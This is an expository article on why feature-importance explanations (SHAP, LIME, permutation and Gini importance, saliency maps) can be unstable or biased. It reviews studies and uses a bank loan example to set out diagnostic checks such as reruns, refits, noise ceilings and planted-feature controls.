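Reliability rises with accuracy in both columns. Tian and Zalesky point out that noise in the brain measurements can't fully explain the low reliability for cognition, because the same measurements gave much more reliable weights for sex. Training noise wasn't the reason either, since reliability exceeded 0.99 when they refitted the ridge and LASSO models to the same people with different random starting conditions.

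A single pair of samples can give a misleading estimate of reliability. For fluid intelligence, the Haufe-transformed weights of kernel ridge regression had an average reliability of 0.23, but the standard deviation across the 100 splits was 0.30, so one research group could easily have found a reliability of 0.5 and another zero.

Many earlier studies had reported that important connections were fairly consistent. Tian and Zalesky attributed this consistency to a common shortcut, comparing the weights from different rounds of cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their cases, so their weights are bound to be similar. When they used the shortcut on their own data, reliability was above 0.98, even though independent samples had shown it to be poor. A bank that wants to know how its rankings would change with new customers should therefore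 compare models trained on separate groups of customers.

They also found that describing the brain with 15 large networks instead of 300 smaller ones raised the reliability of the weights for cognition from below 0.1 to above 0.3, but lowered accuracy by 9% to 45%, depending on the outcome. This is consistent with the later finding that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and reliability, because changing the features is different from changing the outcome. With 15 networks there are only 105 connections to score. The more stable ranking is also coarser, since it doesn't show which of the smaller regions matter.

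Predictions can also stabilize before attributions do. *optRF*, which presents software for choosing the number of trees in a random forest, gives an example from maize breeding in which the software recommended 5,000 trees for stable predictions and 17,000 for stable importances. Someone who stopped at 5,000 trees because the predictions no longer changed could still get a different importance ranking after retraining.

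### The claim that accuracy must be near 100%

Readers can overstate the link between accuracy and reliability. Lai, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Application of machine learning models on predicting the length of hospital stay*, predicted which elderly patients in Hong Kong would spend more than 21 days in a rehabilitation hospital after a hip fracture. Their best model was 79% accurate, compared with 66% for always guessing a shorter stay.

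The main features differed between Lai and colleagues' models. According to SHAP, the main features in a gradient-boosting model were the patient's previous residence, mobility, age and cognitive score. In the best model, a neural network, the main features were two indicators of which hospital had first treated the patient, the cognitive score, and the time spent in that hospital. Lai and colleagues took this difference as a sign of low reliability and cited the study of 5,260 children for the link between reliability and accuracy. They concluded that when conventional statistics show no correlation, doctors shouldn't base clinical decisions on importances alone unless accuracy is close to 100%.

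The caution about clinical decisions is reasonable, but the study Lai and colleagues cite doesn't support the threshold. It found a reliability of 0.75 for models that explained about 3% of the variation in cognition. The link it found was across different outcomes, and it found no clear relation across different models of one outcome, which is what Lai and colleagues compared. They also didn't measure reliability, which would have meant retraining the same type of model. Two different types of model may rank features differently because they work differently.

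Their statement that no feature correlated significantly with length of stay also conflicts with one of their tables, which gives previous residence a correlation of −0.27 (p ≈ 10⁻¹²⁶). The gradient-boosting model's emphasis on residence therefore had independent support.

A formula from Chen and colleagues shows why good attributions don't require accurate predictions. If the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, the expected squared error of a linear model's predictions is

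$$\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon) + E\big[\Delta w^{T}\,\Sigma\,\Delta w\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the part of the outcome that the features can't predict, $\Delta w$ is the error in the model's weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. More data will shrink the second term but not the first. In the earlier regression with coefficients of 0.10 and 0.05, predictions can never correlate with the outcome at more than about 0.11. With 20,000 cases and independent features, however, the gap between the coefficients is five times the noise, and the flip rate is less than one in a million.

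High accuracy does not guarantee a correct ranking either. If the true weights of connections A and B are 0.10 and 0.02, reversing them adds only 0.0013 to a model's prediction error, because the two connections are nearly interchangeable. That is too little to notice when the noise variance is 1. In the tumour data that Caraker and colleagues used, for example, models classify the tumours almost perfectly but rank many of the near-duplicate features in a different order after retraining.

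### Market data and other tests with different seeds

Financial markets are a natural place to look for unstable attributions because they are hard to predict. In *The best way to select features?*, Man and Chan (2020) used 153 market indicators to try to predict which of 464 trades made by an investment strategy between 2013 and 2019 would be profitable. They also used two synthetic datasets, the tumour data and Boston house prices.

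They trained a random forest on each dataset and ran permutation importance, LIME and SHAP 100 times with different seeds. Tree SHAP would have given identical rankings every time, so they used a version of SHAP that samples random feature orders. To get their instability index, they calculated the variance of each feature's rank across the runs, averaged it over the top $k$ features, and took the square root.

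Permutation importance was the least stable method on the synthetic and public datasets. On the tumour data, SHAP put the same feature first in all 100 runs and LIME put it first in more than 90, but the rank of the top feature under permutation importance varied widely. The comparison isn't quite even, because a single run of LIME fits a separate model for every case, which takes far more computation than a run of permutation importance that shuffles each column once.

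The study doesn't show whether rankings were less stable where the signal was weaker. The table gives each forest's performance with all features, as $R^2$ for regression and AUC for classification (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). It also gives the value the index would have if a method ranked the features at random.

| Dataset | Features | Performance on test data | Index for random rankings | Index fell to zero with 1,000 repeats |
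|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 13 | $R^2$ = 0.81 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Tumours | 30 | AUC = 0.98 | 8.7 | No |
| Synthetic classification | 40 | AUC = 0.84 | 11.5 | No |
| Synthetic regression | 40 | $R^2$ = 0.86 | 11.5 | No |
| Trades | 153 | AUC = 0.58 | 44.2 | Not tested |

The trading data had by far the weakest signal but also the most features. A feature can move much further in a ranking of 153 than in a ranking of 13, so comparing the index between datasets would be misleading without correcting for the number of features. The last column doesn't follow accuracy either, since the forest classified tumours almost perfectly but the feature ranking for tumours never became fully stable, while the ranking for house prices did. The house price data had the fewest features, which is a simpler explanation for its stable ranking.

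If the forest stays the same, each feature's average score approaches a fixed value as repeats are added, so any two features with different true scores will eventually settle into the right order. Man and Chan therefore go too far when they conclude from the last column that the methods don't converge to one set of features even with many repeats. A thousand repeats reduce the noise in the average by a factor of about 32, which may not be enough when the gaps between true scores are tiny. Each synthetic dataset contained 20 features of pure noise, whose true scores should be nearly equal. In one test, Man and Chan removed the redundant features and the instability persisted, but the noise features were still there.

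### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on confident predictions (probability above 0.9 or below 0.1) and uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). The explanations of the uncertain predictions generally changed more. On the Give Me Some Credit data, however, the explanations of the confident predictions changed more for several types of model.

They suggest that some confident predictions have small attributions with small gaps between them. SHAP attributions, for example, add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. If the average predicted risk of default is 7% and the model predicts 5% for one applicant, that is a confident prediction of repayment, but the attributions account for a difference of only two percentage points. Unless large positive and negative attributions cancel out, they must all be small, and a little noise can then change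 their order.

### Stable scores that are wrong

A ranking can also be stable because the method makes the same error every time. Chen and colleagues express this by splitting the error in feature importance into two parts. Let $f_G$ be the list of true importances, $f_S$ the list estimated from sample $S$, and $\bar f$ the average of the estimates over all possible samples. Then

$$E\,\|f_G - f_S\|^2 = \|f_G-\bar f\|^2 + E\,\|f_S-\bar f\|^2$$

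where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared differences over all features. The first term on the right is the bias, or how far the average estimate is from the truth. The second is the variance, or how much the estimates differ between samples. Repeated runs reveal only the variance.

Suppose the bank has two methods for scoring five features. The first is right on average, but each score has a noise variance of 4, so its expected total squared error is 20. The second gives the same scores every time, but each is off by 2, so its total squared error is also 20. Averaging ten independent runs reduces the first method's error to 2 and leaves the second's at 20, so anyone who chose the more stable method would get the one that averaging can't improve.

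Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a regression that penalizes large weights so strongly that every weight shrinks to zero. The weights would be the same in every sample but would reveal nothing about the brain. Their own results may contain a milder case. Kernel ridge regression had more reliable Haufe-transformed weights for cognition than linear ridge regression (0.75 against 0.68) but predicted less accurately (0.16 against 0.25). They suggest that kernel ridge regression's weights may have had more bias, but they also mention other explanations, such as a nonlinear relationship between connectivity and cognition, and the study doesn't show which is right.

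The formula applies to scores, and the size of a bias in the scores doesn't determine its effect on the ranking. If a method halves every attribution in the loan model, its scores are badly biased but its ranking is correct. If two features have attributions of 4.0 and 3.9, a bias of 0.2 in one of them can reverse their order.

The true importances also depend on whether the question is about the model or the world, so the same scores can be unbiased for the bank's auditor and biased for the economist.

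### SHAP with averaged background data

The choice of 100 random background rows was a major source of noise in Kernel SHAP. An obvious remedy is to replace those rows with a summary of the training data. K-Means summarises the data by sorting it into clusters and using the centre of each, weighted by cluster size. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated explanations much more consistent.

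They then compared the explanations with a reference that used the entire training set as background. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the average distance from the reference was 0.026 to 0.051 with K-Means, depending on the model, and 0.006 to 0.010 with random rows. The results for the top three features of a decision tree were even clearer:

| Background for the decision tree | Explanations whose top three differed from the reference by more than the threshold |
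|---|---|
| 100 random rows | 6% |
| CTE, which selects a representative set of rows | 16% |
| K-Means | 89% |

A cluster centre is an average customer, and a model's output for an average customer can differ from its average output for real ones. Suppose a model adds one point to an applicant's risk score for three or more missed payments. Half of the bank's customers have missed none and half have missed four. If an applicant has also missed four, the correct attribution is 0.5, because customers get half a point on average. If all the customers are replaced with a single average one, who has missed two payments and gets no points, the applicant's attribution doubles to 1. If debt contributes 0.7 in both cases, debt falls from first place to second. With 100 clusters the distortion will usually be smaller, but rerunning the method can't remove it.

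By contrast, explanations based on random background rows are correct on average, because the SHAP values for a background dataset are the average of the values for its individual rows. The explanations vary from run to run, but using more rows or averaging more runs reduces the variation.

Hwang and colleagues avoid calling the K-Means results wrong. Changing the background changes the quantity that SHAP is meant to compute, and K-Means may compute that new quantity correctly. But a bank that wants to compare an applicant with its actual customers would get a different comparison, and the consistency of the results would make the problem harder to notice. The decision tree is a cleaner example of this than the neural networks. For some of the networks, the reconstructed model output also differed between the sampled and reference runs, so the background may not be the only cause of the distances.

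### Two importance measures for random forests

Biologists had a similar argument in 2011 about random forests, which have two common importance measures, permutation importance and Gini importance. Gini importance adds up how much each feature improves the separation of the classes when the trees split on it.

Calle and Urrea (2011), in *Letter to the editor*, argued that researchers should check whether rankings are stable, and compared permutation importance with Gini importance on real and simulated data. The real data came from patients with bladder cancer and had 723 features. Small changes to the data, such as leaving out a tenth of the patients, greatly altered the permutation importance ranking, while the Gini importance ranking was more robust.

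Kristin Nicodemus replied later that year that the stable measure, Gini importance, could be misleading. In her simulations, Gini importance, unlike permutation importance, was sensitive to correlations between features and to how common each category of a feature was, even when these had nothing to do with the outcome. When features were strongly correlated, Gini rankings were also less stable than permutation rankings, so the original finding depended on the data.

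*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* warned that importances can be unreliable when features differ in scale or in their number of categories. Suppose a bank adds two useless columns to its data, a coin flip and a random number between 0 and 1. A tree can split the coin flip in only one place, but with 1,000 customers it can split the random number in 999. By chance, some of those splits will separate good and bad borrowers slightly better than the coin flip does. Gini importance is computed from the training data, so it counts these chance improvements and will rank the random number above the coin flip in almost every sample.

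Permutation importance on new data should score both columns at about zero, and their order will be close to random. A stability test would favour Gini importance here, although the columns are equally useless and should tie. When the true gap is zero, an unbiased method has to be unstable unless it can report ties.

### A reliability index that a constant can maximise

Some newer measures of explanation quality acknowledge this limitation. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index. It measures how far an explanation moves, on average, after a small change that shouldn't matter much, such as a little noise in the input, a duplicated feature or further training of the model. If $\Delta$ is the average distance, the index is

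$$\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

and an explanation that never changes scores 1.

They test an "explainer" that returns the same numbers for every input to show that a high score can be worthless. The table compares it with three others on how steady the explanations are from one time step to the next, and on how well a simple model predicts using only each explainer's top-ranked features.

| Explainer | Reliability over time | $R^2$ with top-ranked features |
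|---|---|---|
| Same numbers for every input | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average attribution for every input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Scores based only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 0.87 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. The constant explainer proves that it is not sufficient. But in the table, the least reliable explainer was the most useful, which casts doubt on whether reliability is necessary. Explanations should change if the reasons for a prediction change. If an applicant loses a job between two assessments, a good explanation of the new score will differ from the old one, and the index will penalize that difference.

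The index also depends on the units when it uses ordinary distance. The score of 0.21 for gradient × input comes from an average distance of 3.87. Dividing its attributions by ten would reduce the distance to 0.387 and raise the score to 0.72 without changing any ranks. In the main benchmark, random explanations had an average distance over time of less than 0.01 on all three datasets, which gives a near-perfect score. Yet they did very badly when the input changed slightly. One of the distances for SHAP is −0.29, which is impossible for an average distance and suggests an error in the calculation or the table. The scores therefore need checking before anyone uses them to choose a method.

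An experiment with photographs shows the difference between reliability and faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model uses. Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 for reliability when Sengupta and colleagues added a little noise to the images. They then deleted pixels in order of importance, which should steadily weaken the prediction if the ranking is right, but the prediction rose and fell. The explanations mostly highlighted edges, and Sengupta and colleagues suspect that the method gave too much weight to edges and textures and too little to more meaningful parts of the image. The deletion test has a weakness, since a photograph with missing pixels is unlike the network's training images, but it can reveal an error that repeats on every rerun.

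## How to tell unstable attributions from a faulty method

A data scientist can often find out why two explanation methods disagree by testing the possible causes one at a time. Suppose the bank ranks 20 features with two methods, and the rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.25. Six checks, starting with the cheapest, narrow down the cause:

1. Match the target quantities, to remove disagreement that comes from different settings.
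2. Rerun each method on one fixed model with more and more samples until it repeats itself, to remove explainer noise.
3. Refit the model with new seeds and new customers, to measure the reliability of each method.
4. Compare the observed correlation with the noise ceiling, to see whether noise alone could explain it.
5. Count the pairs of features that the methods confidently put in opposite orders, to find disagreement that noise can't explain.
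6. Run controls with a known answer, to catch a method that makes the same mistake every time.

An auditor who cares only about the model in use can skip the refits and take the reliabilities from the reruns.

### Settings and reruns

*Null importance* (2026) distinguishes functional, conditional and risk-based senses in which a feature can be unimportant, so even a score of zero can mean different things. The protocol that Sarpong and Commey propose covers most of the settings that need to match between two methods, such as the model output and the baseline. If matching the settings raises the correlation to nearly 1, neither method was at fault. Some pairs of methods can't be matched. For example, the plain gradient has no baseline. Disagreement between such methods is never enough to show a fault, so the controls are needed to test for one.

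For the reruns, the data scientist can keep doubling the number of samples until two independent runs agree almost perfectly. Goldwasser and Hooker give a formula for the number of samples per feature that should separate features $i$ and $j$:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of single samples. The formula suits estimators that average separate samples for each feature. If two scores differ by 0.02, both standard deviations are 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the formula gives about 1,730 samples. But a test with that many samples succeeds only half the time, and the 10% margin that Goldwasser and Hooker suggest raises that to 54%. An 80% chance of success requires about 3,530 samples.

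Goldwasser and Hooker warn that adding samples until the test succeeds produces too many false results, because the test can succeed by chance each time it is run. A simple solution is to choose the number of samples from a pilot run, discard the pilot, and test once.

Too few samples can make a sound method look faulty. In *XAI-Units* (2025), Lee, Wong and colleagues tested explanation methods on small hand-built networks with known correct attributions. On a network that computes a logical AND of ten inputs, Kernel SHAP had a mean squared error of 0.355, while another Shapley estimator had 0.010. Lee and colleagues attribute Kernel SHAP's weak results on such networks to its use of a linear approximation. But Kernel SHAP's regression gives exact Shapley values for any model if it uses every subset of features, and ten inputs have only 1,024 subsets. Too few samples are a more likely cause,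 and a run with more samples would settle the question.

### Refits and the noise ceiling

The bank could measure training noise and sample noise together by dividing its customers into 20 separate groups and training one model on each. If it compares rankings only between different groups, it gets both reliabilities and an observed correlation free of shared errors.

All three figures are estimates, so the corrected correlation needs an interval. A bootstrap provides one by drawing 20 groups with replacement, recalculating all three figures from the same draw, and repeating this several hundred times. The data scientist has to leave out comparisons of a group with itself, which would have a correlation of 1 and inflate the reliabilities. Drawing individual customers with replacement and retraining would lower them, because it adds a second layer of sample noise.

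Basavaraj and Kumar suggest classifying the effects they measure in attention heads by reliability. They call an effect reliable at 0.6 or above, attenuated between 0.3 and 0.6, and unresolvable below 0.3. These cut-offs are conventions, but the lowest category is a useful warning, as the following cases show.

### Three cases with a correlation of 0.25

The same observed correlation can have different causes. The last column of the table gives the correlation the bank should expect if it averages method A over ten groups and method B over the other ten.

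| Case | Reliability of A | Reliability of B | Noise ceiling | Corrected correlation | Expected after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods noisy | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Both methods steady | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One method noisy | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

When both methods are noisy, noise explains most of the disagreement, since 0.25 is not far below the ceiling of 0.32. But the estimate of 0.77 is rough. It would be 1.12 if both reliabilities were 0.1 lower, and 0.59 if both were 0.1 higher. The last column gives a check that avoids dividing by an uncertain number. If averaging raises the observed correlation from 0.25 to about 0.64, the noise explanation is right.

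When both methods are steady, the difference between them is real. The same changes in the reliabilities would keep the corrected correlation between 0.27 and 0.35, and averaging would barely help. The difference may come from a setting such as the baseline, so it doesn't show that either method is faulty. The data scientist should recheck the settings and then run the controls.

In the remaining case, method B is the noisy one. Averaging B alone over ten groups would raise the expected correlation to 0.47, which is most of the improvement from averaging both methods. The corrected value of 0.61 suggests that the methods also measure somewhat different quantities, but B's reliability is below Basavaraj and Kumar's lowest cut-off. The bank should average B's scores before interpreting the remaining disagreement.

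The correction fails when a reliability is close to zero. With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.02, the ceiling is 0.13. The observed correlation would then be about 0.13 if the two methods target the same quantity and about 0 if their targets are unrelated, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. The estimate of the lower reliability could also easily be negative, which would leave the ceiling undefined. The cause of the low agreement stays unresolved until the lower reliability is raised, and raising it from 0.02 to 0.5 would require averaging 49 independent runs.

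### Confident contradictions

The data scientist can compare features in pairs to find which ones the methods disagree about, since a single correlation doesn't show this, and keep only the pairs whose order is clear under both methods. One way is to average each method's results over its own ten groups, divide the difference between the two features' averages by the standard error of that difference, and require a ratio of at least 3 under both methods. A pair that passes this test is a confident contradiction if the two methods put its features in opposite orders.

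The threshold of 3 is high because twenty features make 190 pairs, any of which could produce a contradiction by chance. With ten groups per method, a pair with no true gap exceeds 3 in a given direction about 0.75% of the time. In the worst case, where one method separates every pair clearly and the other can't separate any, noise alone would produce one or two contradictions on average. At the usual threshold of 1.96, it could produce about eight.

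The number of confident pairs matters as much as the number of contradictions. Finding no contradictions among 120 confident pairs is good evidence that the methods agree wherever the data can separate the features, but finding none among four is almost no evidence. Listing the features involved also helps, because a single misplaced feature can cause up to 19 contradictions. If debt appears in nearly all of them, the most likely explanation is something specific to debt, such as its baseline.

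Contradictions rule out noise but not a difference in target quantity, as the local and global rankings of the loan model showed.

### Planted features

To find a faulty method, the data scientist needs a case with a known correct answer, which synthetic data can provide. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces a benchmark of artificial datasets for which researchers can calculate true Shapley values efficiently.

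The bank can also plant features in its own model without retraining it. Let $z$ be a column of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$f'(x,z) = f(x) + cz$$

where $f$ is the existing model and $c$ is the chosen effect. The exact SHAP value of the new feature is $cz$, and the other features' values don't change. For permutation importance, the bank must add $cz$ to the outcomes as well, or the planted feature would not improve the predictions. Measured by squared error, its importance is then $2c^2$ on average. With three planted features whose effects are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, both methods should recover the same order. A method that still gets it wrong after averaging many runs is faulty.

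This control covers only independent features with simple additive effects. A method could pass it and still mishandle interactions or correlated features, so a thorough test would also include both.

The tests in *XAI-Units* uncovered a fault in how the software library Captum implements DeepLIFT. In one hand-built network, some inputs add the same amount to the raw score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities. Lee and colleagues measured each method's error by how much importance it gave these inputs. Six of the seven methods had an error of 0.000, but DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends a normalisation step for explanations of raw scores, but Captum applied it to explanations of probabilities. When Lee and colleagues explained the raw scores with normalisation, the error fell to 0.000. On ordinary trained networks for the same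 task, Captum's original code had an error of only 0.002, so a test that used only trained models could have missed the problem.

Another difficulty is that a model trained on data with planted effects may not use the planted features as intended. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) describes a dataset with three informative features and seven redundant ones made by mixing the informative features with noise. When the redundant features contained little noise, LIME's explanations matched the model much better than they matched the planted truth. The paper interprets this as the model relying more on the redundant features. LIME would have failed a control that counted only the three informative features as important, even though it described the model correctly. *Null importance* avoids this problem by making predictions with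 the true function instead of a fitted model.

The correct answer also depends on how the designers define it. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trained a neural network on three features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They defined a feature's true importance as the change in the network's output when the feature drops by one step, which is nearly the definition of a gradient. On their similarity measure, which has a maximum of 1, the plain gradient scored 0.98, Integrated Gradients 0.64 and Kernel SHAP 0.60.

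Miró-Nicolau and colleagues treat these results as differences in fidelity to the model, but Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP measured a different quantity because they compared the input with a baseline of zero. By their definition of fidelity, the plain gradient would be perfect on the loan model and the exact SHAP values would fail. A planted-feature control can show that a method is faulty only if the planted answer is the quantity the method is meant to compute.

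### Randomised weights and permuted labels

Other controls don't require a known correct answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two for explanations of image classifiers. One was the random-weights test mentioned earlier, which they applied layer by layer from the output. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If an explanation stays the same after either change, it can't depend on what the network learned.

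The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, barely changed when the weights became random. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values before calculating the Spearman correlation. With absolute values, the explanations still resembled the originals after several layers had been randomized, but with signed values the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by the input's difference from a baseline, so part of the image's pattern remains in the explanation even when the gradient is random.

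In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later questioned how much the tests reveal. They pointed out that a standard image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct explanation might highlight it for both a trained and an untrained network. They therefore built tasks in which the correct explanations should differ between the two networks. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to help users choose between methods.

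*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* reports that Guided Backpropagation did better than several gradient methods at predicting how a network responds when parts of the image are hidden. The paper also explains that randomizing the later layers may change a faithful explanation only a little, because random weights there can't restore the parts of an image that the trained early layers filter out.

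Researchers still use the weight test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges its shortcomings and includes it as a complementary diagnostic, but interprets low similarity as a sign that the attributions depend strongly on the trained weights. Pure noise would also produce low similarity, so a data scientist should first confirm that the method gives consistent attributions when rerun on the original network.

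With tabular data, permuted labels can also show whether some features rank higher for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The bank can shuffle the repayment outcomes among its customers, retrain the model, calculate the attributions and repeat. No feature predicts a shuffled outcome, so the rankings from separate shuffles should have a correlation of about zero. If the correlation is 0.3 instead, something other than repayment is raising some features' ranks, such as having more distinct values. The same effect may account for part of the method's reliability on the real data.

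This control can't show whether the method or the model is responsible. A tree-based model that memorises shuffled outcomes may really use features with many values more often, and exact SHAP values should reflect that.

### Weakening the signal in steps

If noise causes the disagreement, weakening the signal further should make it worse in a predictable way. *Local MDI+* (2025) tests importance measures for tree-based models on synthetic data with 0%, 5%, 10% or 15% of the labels flipped and samples of 300, 500 or 1,000 cases. Flipping a share $q$ of yes-or-no labels at random multiplies each feature's covariance with the outcome by $1-2q$, so flipping 15% leaves 70% of the signal. Flipping 25% would halve the signal, which should destabilize a ranking about as much as using only a quarter of the data, which would double the noise.

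Suppose both of the bank's methods have a reliability of 0.80 with all the data. The table shows what the bank should observe if the target quantities correlate at 0.9 or at 0.3.

| Share of the data | Reliability of each method | Observed correlation if targets correlate at 0.9 | Observed correlation if targets correlate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
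| Quarter | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Eighth | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The observed correlation falls in both columns, but the corrected correlation should stay at 0.9 or 0.3. If it changes, something besides noise is affecting it. For example, a model trained on fewer customers may miss interactions, which could bring the two methods' target quantities closer together.

The series can also narrow the gaps between features without making the outcome harder to predict. In their synthetic tests, Conti and colleagues drew the true importances from ranges of 0.4–1, 0.6–1 and 0.8–1, and the reliable top section of the ranking shrank as the range narrowed. The bank could plant features with effects of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and then with effects of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32, to see how small a gap each method can detect.

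*Local MDI+* measures how well a method separates signal features from noise features. A method could get a perfect score while ranking the signal features in random order, so the score is a poor measure of how stable the top ranks are. A graded series also can't show that a method is correct, because a consistent error would remain at every step.

### From results to a diagnosis

The table combines the checks. More than one row can apply, since a noisy method may also be faulty.

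| Pattern of results | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The correlation rises to nearly 1 once the settings match | Different target quantities |
| Rankings change between reruns on one model, and the correlation rises with more samples | Explainer noise |
| Both reliabilities are low but measurable, the corrected correlation is near 1, and confident contradictions are rare | Weak signal |
| Only one reliability is low, and averaging that method raises the correlation | One noisy method |
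| Both methods are reliable and pass controls for their own target quantities, but many pairs contradict | The methods measure different things |
| Two methods with the same target quantity still differ after their outputs stop changing | At least one faulty method |
| A method gets planted features wrong after averaging, judged by its own target quantity | That method is faulty, even if others agree with it |
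| A reliability is near zero, few pairs are confident, or the interval for the corrected correlation runs from low to nearly 1 | Unresolved |

If the result is unresolved, the bank needs more runs or more customers to find out whether both methods are sound, and it shouldn't publish a full ranking in the meantime.

### What to report instead of a full ranking

A tie between features is often the most accurate result. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an outcome depends on features $x_1$ and $x_2$ in exactly the same way. Five neural networks all predicted well, and $x_2$ ranked higher in four of them. The exception had the second-lowest error of the five. The average attributions were 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, so averaging would have ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$ with no basis in the data.

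Laberge and colleagues instead report that one feature outranks another only when every model within a chosen error limit agrees. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ tie above $x_3$, which ranks above $x_4$. A looser limit admits more models and so leaves fewer orderings on which they all agree.

Another option is to give each feature a range of ranks. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) constructs the ranges so that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, every range includes its feature's true rank. Readers can pick out the top features after seeing the ranges without invalidating the guarantee, but the ranges can be wide. If users need only the main features, Goldwasser and Hooker's tests can verify the top few in order, or as an unordered set whose size the bank must choose in advance.

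Near-duplicate features are often easier to rank as a group. In the earlier example, the weights of brain connections A and B swapped between samples, but their sum stayed the same. The bank should form these groups before it sees the attributions and report each group's size, because a large group of weak features can outrank a single strong feature.

For a refused applicant, the bank might then report that debt was the main reason for the decision, followed by salary and credit score in no particular order.
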